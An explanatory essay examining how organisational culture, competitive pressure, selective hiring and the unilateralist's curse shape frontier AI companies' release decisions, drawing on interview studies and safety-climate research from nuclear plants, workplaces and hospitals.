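# How company culture affects the way powerful AI systems are released

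## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People inside those companies decide when a system is ready for the public, who may use it and with which safeguards. According to one account, these decisions go wrong mainly because of company culture. In its simplest form, the claim is that a company strong in engineering but weak in social judgement can do great harm with a powerful system even if nobody there intends it. Social judgement here means the ability to foresee how a product will affect people unlike its makers, and to take those effects seriously. An engineer who tests a chatbot on coding problems and tax forms learns little about what a lonely thirteen-year-old will ask it.

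Former employees have made the claim most loudly. Sarah Wynn-Williams called her 2025 memoir of Facebook *Careless People*. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just left a safety post at OpenAI, wrote that Silicon Valley lacks "wisdom about what it means to care for people" (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (The Business Times, *‘Time for trial and error is over’*). All three have a stake in the answer. The claim is also hard to test as it stands, partly because "culture" can mean almost anything about a workplace.

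### Culture, safety culture and the fate of bad news

In his 1984 article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, the MIT psychologist Edgar Schein defined organisational culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed while learning to cope with the outside world and to hold together. These assumptions have worked well enough that members consider them valid and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to "perceive, think, and feel". More loosely, a company's culture is what its people understand to be normal, rewarded and acceptable to say.

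Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, sorted the signs of a culture into three levels by how visible they are. Artifacts are what a visitor can see: the office layout, the organisation chart, the documents, the way people behave in meetings. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein pointed out that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, and that the buildings alone do not reveal that they meant different things to the two peoples. Below the artifacts are espoused values, the reasons people give for what they do, which may be accurate or may be rationalisations or hopes. Much of an AI company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, belongs at this level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve such documents. Most contained some statement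 of concern from the company's leaders, but eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The grades measure what the companies wrote down, so they do not show whether a tester at any of them could delay a launch.

The deepest level consists of underlying assumptions, which members no longer notice. Schein's example of how they form is a manager who answers falling sales with more advertising. At first her colleagues treat this as only her opinion. If sales recover, and recover again the next time, the group comes to treat it as a fact that advertising works and forgets that anyone doubted it. A company that launches a model after a week of testing, sees no disaster and does the same again could come to assume in the same way that a week is enough. To find such assumptions, Schein advised looking for places where conduct conflicts with stated values, a rule that *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes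 for use in power plants. He then advised asking what drives the conduct.

Schein also thought a group needs a stable membership and a shared history before it has much of a culture, and he expected companies that are very young or keep losing senior executives to have weak ones. This makes it harder to speak of "the culture" of an AI company. Research, product and policy staff may each bring the assumptions of their own profession. At a company such as xAI, founded in 2023, an observer might find several half-formed cultures, or mainly the founder's.

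Safety culture is a narrower idea that comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group expected every operator to answer "But this is what we do already", so it listed signs that someone could check, such as whether the safety policy overrides the production schedule, whether the safety review unit reports to senior management, and whether staff have enough time to do safety work without rushing. It added that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

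Outside nuclear power, safety culture likewise means the part of an organization's culture that determines how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed or cost. The usual measure of it is safety climate, which is what staff say in a survey at a single point in time about how seriously their employer takes safety.

The IAEA defines a good safety culture by its result, proper attention to danger, which can make it circular to explain accidents by a poor one. If the accident is investigators' only evidence that attention failed, then "a poor safety culture caused it" just repeats the finding. The explanation becomes informative when separate evidence, preferably from before the accident, shows what the culture was like. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters elsewhere, suggests what that evidence might look like. According to the paper,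 culture acts indirectly, by affecting which safety actions are available, intelligible and legitimate to the people who might take them. For example, a tester may have the formal power to block a launch but work in a place where anyone who used it would lose their standing.

Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare, classified organisations into three types by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. Pathological organisations focus on power, bureaucratic ones on rules, and generative ones on performing the task. DORA's *generative organizational culture* applies this typology to software teams. In the version reproduced in McGill University's *DevOps and the Importance of Culture*, pathological organisations punish people who bring bad news, bureaucratic ones neglect them, and generative ones train people to report it.

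Suppose that, ten days before a launch, a tester writes a memo saying that in long conversations the new chatbot tells teenagers how to hide an eating disorder from their parents. In a pathological company, the head of the product asks who else has read the memo and takes the tester off the project. In a bureaucratic company, the tester's manager forwards the memo to the team that owns the content policy. That team notes that the policy covers only single answers and puts the memo on the agenda of a committee that meets after the launch. In a generative company, the head of the launch asks for the transcripts that afternoon, delays the release, checks whether the company's other chatbots do the same, and has the tester show other teams how to look for the problem.

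The teenagers fare no better under the bureaucratic company than under the pathological one, even though only the pathological company has anyone who behaves badly in the ordinary sense. The types also make a count of warnings harder to interpret, because a generative company may well have more alarming memos on file than a pathological one, where people have learned not to write them.

### How a company decides to release a model

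A release decision is the choice to make an AI system available, including when, to whom and with which safeguards. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and look for ways around its refusals. The company publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model and describes its abilities, tests and risks. Executives or a committee then approve the launch, which is sometimes to a limited group at first. Under iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards afterwards. In practice the steps overlap, and the company may set a launch date before it has the test results.

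*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats justifying a release as a separate task, in which the developer documents its reasons for going ahead and has them validated. Some regulation, including the EU's, requires developers to give those reasons in a report on the model. Another proposal is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. These documents are useful to anyone trying to explain a decision later. But companies write much of this material for outsiders, so in Schein's terms it mostly records espoused values. Drafts, internal messages and launch calendars would show more, but outsiders tend to see those only through leaks, lawsuits and former employees.

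### Malice, indifference, error and pressure

When a released system does harm, critics and defenders reach for four different explanations and often run them together. They would leave different traces.

Malice means that somebody at the company wanted the harm. It should show up in messages that treat the harm as a goal, or in design choices that make no sense otherwise. Accepting harm for the sake of profit is indifference rather than malice. Concealment after the event is weak evidence of malice, because people also hide their mistakes.

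Indifference means that people had the warning and gave it little weight. The evidence would be a dated memo from the tester, a reply showing that the reader understood it, and then either silence or an answer about user numbers. The best evidence is a small fix left undone, because a company cannot easily claim that it had to skip work that would take two engineers a week.

Honest but mistaken belief would leave different records: tests that looked for the danger before launch, written forecasts that turned out wrong, objections that someone answered on their merits, and a quick change of course once the facts came in. But a test finds only what its designers thought to look for, so a team that never considers a thirteen-year-old user will sincerely report that it found no problems.

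If outside pressure explains a release, people at the company saw the danger, cared about it and released the system anyway, because waiting would have lost them the market or the money to continue. The usual form is competitive pressure, the push to release sooner because a rival might get there first. We would then expect launch dates to move when a rival makes an announcement, and staff to write that they would gladly wait if others did. The strongest evidence would be companies with quite different people and habits doing the same thing at about the same time.

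The claim about culture covers honest error and indifference. People who make an honest error fail to foresee harm, while indifferent people fail to give it weight, and social judgement requires doing both. Proof of malice would refute the claim in that particular case. Pressure is a more serious rival explanation because it could make culture a minor factor in every case.

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), focuses on pressure. It begins with Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such a clever machine would lack insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and ask whether its course was a good idea. Then it struck him that such machines already exist and that "we just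 call them corporations". The people in charge are presumably capable of insight, he wrote, "but capitalism doesn’t reward them for using it", and it erodes that ability by replacing their own judgement of what is good with the market's.

If that is right, hiring wiser people would change little. Yet Chiang closed by asking companies to have a wake-up call, as individuals do, and to rethink how they practise capitalism without giving it up. The appeal is hopeless if companies lose out in the market for showing insight as reliably as his argument requires. If some companies can heed it while others do not, then culture matters. Chiang's examples, such as Facebook's old motto "Move fast and break things" and Uber's car loans to drivers with bad credit, illustrate his argument but do not show how much choice companies have, because he did not examine any decision from the inside.

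The blogger Scott Alexander criticized a different part of the essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Chiang had argued that technologists who fear superintelligent AI are projecting their own conduct onto it. Alexander replied that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never exist. The reply seems sound, but it does not affect Chiang's account of companies.

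Competitive pressure and culture can also act together. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that competition drove Boeing to update its 737 with new engines and to bypass certain checks, but he also blamed Boeing's own culture. Both explanations may be right. Pressure would explain why Boeing hurried, and culture would explain why nobody stopped it. To divide the blame between them, we would need to know what a different company would have done in the same position.

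### Three kinds of evidence

Most of what outsiders know about AI releases comes from reconstructions of single decisions, based on memos, testimony and technical logs. This method gets closest to showing what people knew and when, which is needed to tell indifference from honest error. Its main weakness is hindsight. Dobbe writes that people tend to dwell on what someone did wrong and neglect what made sense at the time, and that a "root cause seduction" draws investigators towards too narrow an explanation. His example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Most journalists focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board also named her role as the probable cause, but it listed poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency as well, and traced all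 three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

Chernobyl has been interpreted in more than one way. *Chernobyl*, a retrospective by the consultancy Aerossurance, describes a view that the operators put the reactor in a dangerous state but broke no vital operating policies, because nobody had set any out. AI cases add a selection problem, because people reconstruct the launches that went badly and seldom the ones where a tester wrote an equally worried memo and nothing went wrong.

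Comparing companies under the same pressure partly addresses this problem. If culture matters, companies facing the same rival's launch in the same months should respond differently, and an observer who knew how each had treated earlier warnings should be able to guess which will cut its testing short. If they all cut testing by similar amounts, pressure explains more than culture does. But there are only a handful of such companies, and they differ in much besides culture, including cash, existing customers and exposure to lawsuits. A company with a billion users has more to lose from a bad chatbot than a newcomer, so its caution may be self-interest. Some companies also leak more than others, which makes them look worse.

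Studying one firm before and after a change, such as a new chief executive or a purge of its safety staff, holds many of those differences constant. IT Revolution, a publisher on technology management, compares NASA in the Apollo years with NASA in the Space Shuttle years and sees a real difference in how eagerly it sought information, though it warns about hindsight. But by the Shuttle years the agency also had a different spacecraft and mission. It is rare for only one thing to change. An AI company that replaces its head of safety may in the same year take on new investors, double its staff and train a far more capable model. Timing is also misleading, because companies often reform just after something has gone badly wrong. Serious accidents are rare, so the year after a reform would usually be quiet even if the reform had no effect.

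## How well-meaning staff can produce a careless release

A company can release something dangerous even if nearly all its employees would rather it didn't. Vojta Kovarik's 2025 post on the internet forum LessWrong, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, describes several ways this might happen at an AI company. Kovarik first argues that a company that cared only about its finances would regard going bankrupt and perishing along with the rest of the world as equally bad, because it would lose everything either way.

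Kovarik then imagines a company with two options, whose effects everybody knows. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and no other effect. Option B is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share. If the end of the world counts as losing the whole market share, the company's average loss is 10% under A and 20% under B, so a company that considered only its finances would choose A. Its employees would choose B because they want to live. The example is crude, as Kovarik admits, but a company's financial interests can also conflict with what its staff want when the harms are much smaller. If a chatbot encourages eating disorders, its maker loses only what it pays in lawsuits and fines and the revenue from customers who leave, which may be far less than the harm.

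### Why good employees might go along

Companies often pay people to act against their preferences. Kovarik thinks huge salaries and the chance to shape the future could have some of the same effect at AI companies, but a decent person might turn such offers down. He is more interested in mechanisms that would also work on decent people.

One cause of careless releases is selective hiring. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a company that hires those who consider the danger small will have staff who sincerely believe that the profitable option is also the right one. The company might also favour people who are too shy to object.

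Objecting is also a coordination problem, because it works only if enough people do it together. Suppose the tester whose memo warned that a new chatbot teaches teenagers to hide an eating disorder refuses to approve the launch. The company can give her job to somebody who will approve it, so she loses her job and the teenagers get the same chatbot. Unless she can count on her colleagues, and anyone the company might hire in their place, to refuse too, going along will look like the sensible choice. Kovarik does not think it always is. He notes in a footnote that replacing her takes time and that the replacement is probably less skilled, since otherwise the company would have hired that person already. He advises people not to comply with things they oppose.

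Teams that rarely talk to each other may also each know only part of a danger. Suppose one team knows that teenagers use the chatbot for hours at night, another that its safety filter checks each answer separately, and a third that the model becomes more agreeable as a conversation gets longer. None of these facts is alarming by itself, and nobody at the company knows all three.

Promotion works more slowly. If managers give staff and money to the teams that contribute most to revenue, people who are good at finding problems will have less of both each year, even at a company that says it takes safety seriously. Kovarik also mentions the legal duty to shareholders, but he is unsure whether it constrains anyone much or is mostly an excuse.

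This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies compete, and those whose hiring and promotion habits happen to help profits tend to grow. Kovarik offers his list of mechanisms only to show that such a company is possible. He does not know how strongly each mechanism operates, and he allows that the overall effect inside real companies could even be to encourage responsible behaviour.

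The argument undermines the common inference that a company of decent people is a safe one. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard*, another LessWrong post, describes a conversation about which organisations were fit to develop advanced AI. The author's acquaintance listed some that seemed generally trustworthy and agreed that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, would also qualify. The author was surprised, and did not consider Lightcone a high-reliability organisation at all.

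### A reply from inside OpenAI

An OpenAI employee replied to Kovarik in the comments that selective hiring is "very real". According to the employee, many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who join and care a lot often become stressed and leave. In the employee's view, the vast majority of the staff do not consider extinction a serious possibility, and probably most do not really take artificial general intelligence seriously either, although building it is the company's stated aim.

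The employee thought that dividing information between teams had mattered little so far. Teams at any large company fail to talk to one another by default, and knowing more would not make many people worry. The employee thought promotion did play a part, and that people get resources for work that is obviously useful to the company. Safety research therefore does best if it improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure in a model that customers already use. The employee knew of only one dismissal that somebody could describe as punishment for acting on fears of extinction, and called its circumstances complicated. Most worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

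These are the guesses of one person who still worked at the company. The remark that most colleagues do not take extinction seriously is easier to believe because it reflects badly on OpenAI. The claim about dismissals is harder to assess, because a company can sideline people until they resign instead of dismissing them. Another commenter argued that if worried people stay away and those already inside feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out. The employee attributed more of this to ordinary growth. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and recruits from elsewhere clustered into "little googletowns and amazontowns" with their old employers' habits. This fits Schein's view that a group needs a stable membership to have much of a culture.

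### What selection does to beliefs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far selective hiring alone could distort what a company's staff believe. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but nobody knows this, and each potential employee makes a private estimate. The estimates follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 10% and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm, so half the people guess too high, half guess too low, and about two-thirds come within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. Suppose also that people take the job only if they estimate the risk at below 5%.

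An estimate of 5% is half the true figure, and the natural logarithm of one half is −0.69. The people who qualify are therefore those more than 0.69 standard deviations below the middle, about 24% of everyone. The median member of that group is at the 12th percentile, 1.17 standard deviations below the middle, which corresponds to an estimate of about 3%.

So the typical insider estimates the risk at less than a third of its real level, even though nobody has lied to her and her reasoning may be as good as anyone's. If she checks her estimate with colleagues, they will broadly agree with it. She would have to ask the three-quarters who stayed away to discover the error. A second filter operates after people join, because those whose estimates rise are the most likely to leave.

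The distortion depends on how much people disagree to begin with. With half the spread (a standard deviation of 0.5), only about 8% of people would qualify, and the median insider would believe the risk is about 4%. The calculation also assumes that people in general are about right about the risk. If the true figure were 3%, the insiders would be correct and everyone else would be overestimating it, perhaps because the insiders know the technology better. A gap between the beliefs of staff and outsiders is therefore evidence of selection or of inside knowledge, and does not by itself show who is mistaken.

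A company that recruits people because they worry about AI, as Anthropic does, would select staff differently. Its staff might put the risk at 10% or more but be unusually confident that their own employer will handle it well.

Another objection to Kovarik concerned that kind of confidence. In his story, employees would like the company to stop but cannot make it. A commenter replied that many employees at AI companies think the risky course is right, because if their company went bankrupt, its influence would pass to somebody more reckless. While the company survives, it can argue for good policies or show rivals that some safety measures are cheap. The commenter considered this motive at least as important as the ones Kovarik described. The OpenAI employee also reported that people justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they did not.

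Stopping might help nobody if a rival really would release the same model with fewer safeguards, though how often companies are in that position is a separate question. The commenter was troubled that so many people in so many companies believe this argument. If the staff of two rivals each think the other company would use its power worse, at most one group can be right. An employee who finds the argument convincing could ask whether her counterpart at the rival finds it just as convincing, and what she knows that her counterpart does not.

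### Five honest firms and one mistake

Even if hiring distorted nobody's beliefs, having several companies would create a problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members care only about the common good, and each acts if she thinks the step is beneficial. Because one member can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the group, and that member has usually overestimated the benefit. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have paid too much.

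One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm.

In the mathematical version, a step has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it as V plus an independent random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a given agent mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one is 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose, again for illustration, that releasing a model has a true value of −1 and that the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each firm then judges correctly 84% of the time. With five firms, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one firm releases the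 model is 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies. The agents can pool what they know, though they may still disagree. An agent who cannot consult the others can ask what the step is likely to be worth if she is the only one in favour. With four agents, and true values that typically lie within 1 of zero, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 1. For a release worth −1, this would cut the chance of a mistaken launch from about a half to about 9%. A majority vote among five firms would cut it to about 3%, since three would have to err at once. But companies would have to let their rivals vote on their launches.

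The model assumes independent errors, but AI companies hire from one another and read the same research. If they all made the same mistake, the chance of a bad release would fall back to 16%, so the realistic figure presumably lies between that and the figure for independent errors. According to the paper, the problem is milder when somebody can undo the step. A company can switch off a chatbot, but it cannot recall a model that it has let the public download. The paper's model also leaves out profit. It shows how harm could arise without greed, but not whether any actual release came about that way.

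Whether lifting the curse would be good is also disputed. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks who ignored their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Their hardest example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that the relevant electorate might include outsiders, and that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. The example matters here because an employee who leaks a safety memo is also acting unilaterally, so a rule against acting alone would restrain both a hasty firm and a tester who wanted to warn the public about it.

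### Feeling less responsible, and keeping quiet

The thought that someone else would do it anyway can make a person feel less responsible, whether or not it is true. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people take part in harm without feeling they have broken their own standards. They may tell themselves that the work serves a higher purpose, compare it with something worse, or describe it in mild terms. They may pass responsibility up to a superior or spread it across a group. They may also play down the consequences, see the victims as less than human, or blame them for the harm.

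Most forms of moral disengagement are easy to imagine in the days before a launch. The head of product says the model will one day cure diseases. An engineer calls the eating-disorder transcripts an "edge case", and a manager says the policy team has approved the launch. Each remark makes the speaker a little less uncomfortable, but each may also be true, so it is hard to identify moral disengagement from what people say. Someone who claims that a rival would be worse may be soothing her conscience, or she may be right about the rival. Moral disengagement is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for careless AI releases.

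There is somewhat better evidence that staff keep quiet in front of superiors. For *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 people from four existing teams, three at two large companies and one in an activist group. The teams played a card game about what could go wrong with an AI product, such as an autonomous food delivery service that meets a blind user. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately about how the game compared with discussions at work. They found that the balance of power in the group and the sense of what was in "scope" affected whether people were willing to criticise a project. The game broadened the conversation, but the researchers thought it unlikely to change any product. The sample was small, and many other teams refused to take part because their work was too sensitive.

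Staff can keep quiet about concerns that seem out of scope, even when nobody is afraid to speak up. A fairness checklist makes it easier for staff to raise whatever is on the list, but it may also make other worries, such as whether the company should build the product at all, seem out of place.

### What technology workers told interviewers

Three larger studies give a fuller picture, though they mostly predate the present generation of AI systems. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, finding them partly through one another's recommendations. All of them did some work on "responsible AI", meaning efforts to make AI systems fair and accountable. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them mainly with AI ethics workers and four with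 people in machine learning who had no such role. They had contacted over 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers who chose to respond and interviewed 21 of them.

People who do ethics work for a living, as the interviewees did, are likely to think that their employers should listen to them more. Some of the researchers were insiders too. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google, and Rakova and one of her co-authors worked at Accenture.

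Ali and colleagues found little outright hostility in the accounts they collected. Most product teams were friendly and said they would love to help, but launch deadlines prevented them. An interviewee named Sam (the researchers changed all names) said that "no one was antagonistic" and that teams were just under pressure to get the product out. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after a model was trained, when changes were expensive. A former engineer called Morgan said that sometimes no vice president would support delaying a launch over an ethical issue. The ethics workers had to rely on charm and personal contacts. One of them avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

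Company targets had a similar effect. An interviewee named James had interned at a company that earned its money from user engagement. His job was to find proof that slowing the product down would cost the company less than the harm it prevented, and he did not see anyone there produce it. Features that raised engagement went ahead by default, without anyone having to prove that they were safe. Rakova and colleagues had earlier found much the same among the 26 people they interviewed. Companies most commonly judged these people by work that generated revenue, 14 of them worked on responsible AI on their own, and 11 did it in their own time. Organisations tended to act when they feared bad press, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out. Of Kovarik's mechanisms, reward for commercially useful work has the most evidence, since both studies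 and the OpenAI employee describe it independently.

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where several groups proposed that many people, from individual employees to board members, should be able to veto an AI system. This would help the tester with the memo, but it would also bring back the unilateralist's curse in reverse, as Bostrom and colleagues note of vetoes in general. On the same assumptions as before, if five reviewers could each veto a release worth +1, at least one would wrongly do so 58% of the time. A company that values caution may accept that error rate, but its product teams will press for an exception.

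Divided information appears in the interviews in a less sinister form than Kovarik imagined. James had three bosses in a three-month internship because the company kept rearranging its teams. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations cut ethics workers off from what earlier staff had learned and from the people whose trust they had won. A warning can be lost when the person who received it moves to another department, even if nobody tries to hide it.

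Ali's team also spoke to a director, Siva, who did no ethics work. He bristled when they asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team. He said that launches went through review and that fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva sounds sincere, and a manager like him would report in good faith that a launch had gone well.

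The interviews give much stronger evidence of fear and strain among dissenters than of punishment. Sam said it was risky to be loud about putting on the brakes. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle, without any protection, if something went wrong. Women and members of minorities often described heavier pressure, and many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. One famous case can keep many people from speaking up, even if dismissals are as rare as the OpenAI employee believes.

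An objection seems more likely to succeed when it threatens less of the business. An engineer interviewed by Widder, Zhen and colleagues reported a problem in a simulation of construction cranes. The company, nervous after several accidents in the industry, investigated at once and found a data entry error. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to the business itself but saw no point in saying so, because it would have amounted to asking the founders to close the company. The tester might likewise get a quick fix for a few bad answers about food, but be ignored if she asked whether thirteen-year-olds should have the chatbot. Engineers who depended on their employer for a visa or could not afford to lose their income were even less free to press an objection. The respondents chose to take part, and many worked on ordinary software rather than AI, so the study does not show how common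 such experiences are.

A more recent survey asked developers what they would be willing to build. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), researchers in Oslo analysed answers that 421 developers gave in 2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricts "certain human freedoms or liberties". The example given was a security feature that monitors citizens, which some respondents may have thought justified, and it is easier to say yes in a survey than to build the feature.

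Selective hiring may be the most powerful of the mechanisms, but it has the least systematic evidence. We cannot learn from interviews with people who took technology jobs what the people who refused them believed. Apart from the OpenAI employee's testimony, the case for selective hiring rests mainly on arithmetic and common sense. A company could test it fairly easily by asking everyone it offers a job how likely they think a catastrophe is, then comparing the answers of those who accept with those of people who decline.

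## What nuclear plants, hospitals, aircraft makers and banks show

Interviews can show that people at technology companies feel pressed to keep quiet, but not that their silence leads to accidents. Factories, power stations and hospitals have counted injuries, emergency shutdowns and wrong doses for decades, so researchers there can compare what staff say about their workplace with what goes wrong in it. They find a modest link that varies a good deal from place to place, and part of it comes from accidents affecting culture.

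### Safety climate and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of what goes along with safe behaviour, accidents and injuries at work. It reported the results as correlation coefficients, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two quantities follow a straight-line pattern. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at 0 there is no such pattern, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. A negative correlation between safety climate and injuries means that workplaces with a better safety climate tend to have fewer injuries.

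The correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries was −0.39 for groups, such as crews or plants, whose members largely agreed about how seriously their employer took safety, but only −0.14 for individuals. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is 15% for groups and 2% for individuals. If both measures followed a bell curve, a crew with an above-average safety climate would have fewer injuries than the typical crew about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

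One person's answers reflect her temperament as well as her workplace, and averaging a crew's answers removes some of the effect of temperament. The individual studies also had weaker data, because 92% of their measures of behaviour and accidents were self-reported, as the climate scores were. At group level, nearly two-thirds of the measures came from records or outside observers. But Christian's team searched only for published articles, and studies that find no link may be harder to publish, so the true link could be somewhat weaker than −0.39.

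Climate was more closely correlated with people's behavior than with injuries. It correlated with following the rules (0.40 at group level) and apparently more strongly with voluntary acts such as helping colleagues or raising concerns (0.59), though the margins of error overlap. A memo that nobody asked the tester to write is one such voluntary act.

These findings don't show whether a poor safety climate leads to injuries or injuries worsen the climate. In many of the older studies, researchers surveyed workers after the injuries that the surveys were supposed to predict. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) therefore sorted the studies by timing. Climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24 across 11 samples, and injuries predicted later climate with a correlation of −0.29 across 10. The difference is tiny, and Beus and colleagues concluded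 that the influence probably runs both ways, because workers who see a colleague get badly hurt revise their opinion of management. A bad survey result from the month after a disaster is therefore poor evidence that a bad culture caused the disaster.

The correlation between climate and later injuries also varied widely around the average. Beus and colleagues estimated that its true value could be anywhere from −0.65 in some settings to +0.18 in others. It was weaker in studies that followed injuries for longer. Workers' belief that management was committed to safety was the part of climate most consistently linked to fewer injuries, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range entirely below zero.

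They also found a flaw in many of the questionnaires. Some asked workers how dangerous their job was. On an oil rig, the answer mostly reflects the dangers of the work itself, and such questions made the link between safety culture and past injuries look stronger than it was. A survey that asked an AI company's staff how dangerous their models are would have the same flaw. The answers would depend on the technology, or on whom the company hires, and would reveal little about how managers treat warnings.

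Even with the timing right, old machinery could cause both low morale and injuries. Unreported injuries bias the figures in the other direction if workers hide more of them in bad workplaces, because those workplaces then look safer than they are. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two-thirds of injuries unreported because they fear discipline or losing a bonus.

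### Sixty-three nuclear sites

A reactor accident is a more promising comparison for AI than a minor workplace injury, because many of the possible victims live outside the plant. An earlier literature review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found a widespread belief that safety culture matters, but more evidence from chemical plants than from nuclear ones. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) set out to add evidence from nuclear plants. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third for the nuclear industry's safety institute, which owned the survey data, so all three had some professional interest in finding that safety culture is worth measuring.

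In the summer of 2010 the institute invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to answer an online survey. It received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of the sites operating in the country. Major accidents are too rare for statistical comparison, so Morrow and colleagues used less serious signs of trouble from 2010 and 2011, including unplanned emergency shutdowns, inspectors' findings, impurities in the plant's water and steam systems, and safety complaints to the NRC.

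Sites with better survey scores generally did better. Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and the 11 measures over two years, 13 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, similar to the figures from other industries, though Morrow and colleagues noted that Christian's −0.39 rested on only six studies. The correlation with emergency shutdowns was −0.37 in the survey year and −0.27 the year after. Only three of the measures correlated significantly with the score in both years, and Morrow and colleagues said that one survey could not establish cause.

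The rate of ordinary workplace accidents had no significant link with the overall score in either year. A site with few minor injuries can evidently still run its reactor badly, and a site with many can run it well. This gives AI companies a reason to distrust whichever safety figure is easiest to collect.

In one of the survey's nine parts, almost everyone agreed that they were personally responsible for safety (the average was 6.54 out of 7), but these answers were almost unrelated to how a site performed. Another part asked whether colleagues promptly identify and report problems. Sites that scored badly on this "questioning attitude" had more complaints to the NRC, with correlations of −0.41 that year and −0.48 the next. People seem to go to the regulator when they have given up on their managers. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic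 of the industry, links severe safety problems at the Millstone and Davis-Besse plants to managers who ignored workers or retaliated against them.

### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

A high number of reports can also be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson of Harvard compared eight hospital units, using a survey of how well each team worked and about six months of data on medication errors. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and staff relations had higher error rates.

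She suspected that those teams were simply more willing to talk about their mistakes. So a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor her hypothesis observed the units, interviewed their staff, and ranked the units by how openly people discussed errors. His ranking closely matched the error rates. In the least open units, nurses expected to be blamed for mistakes and kept quiet about them.

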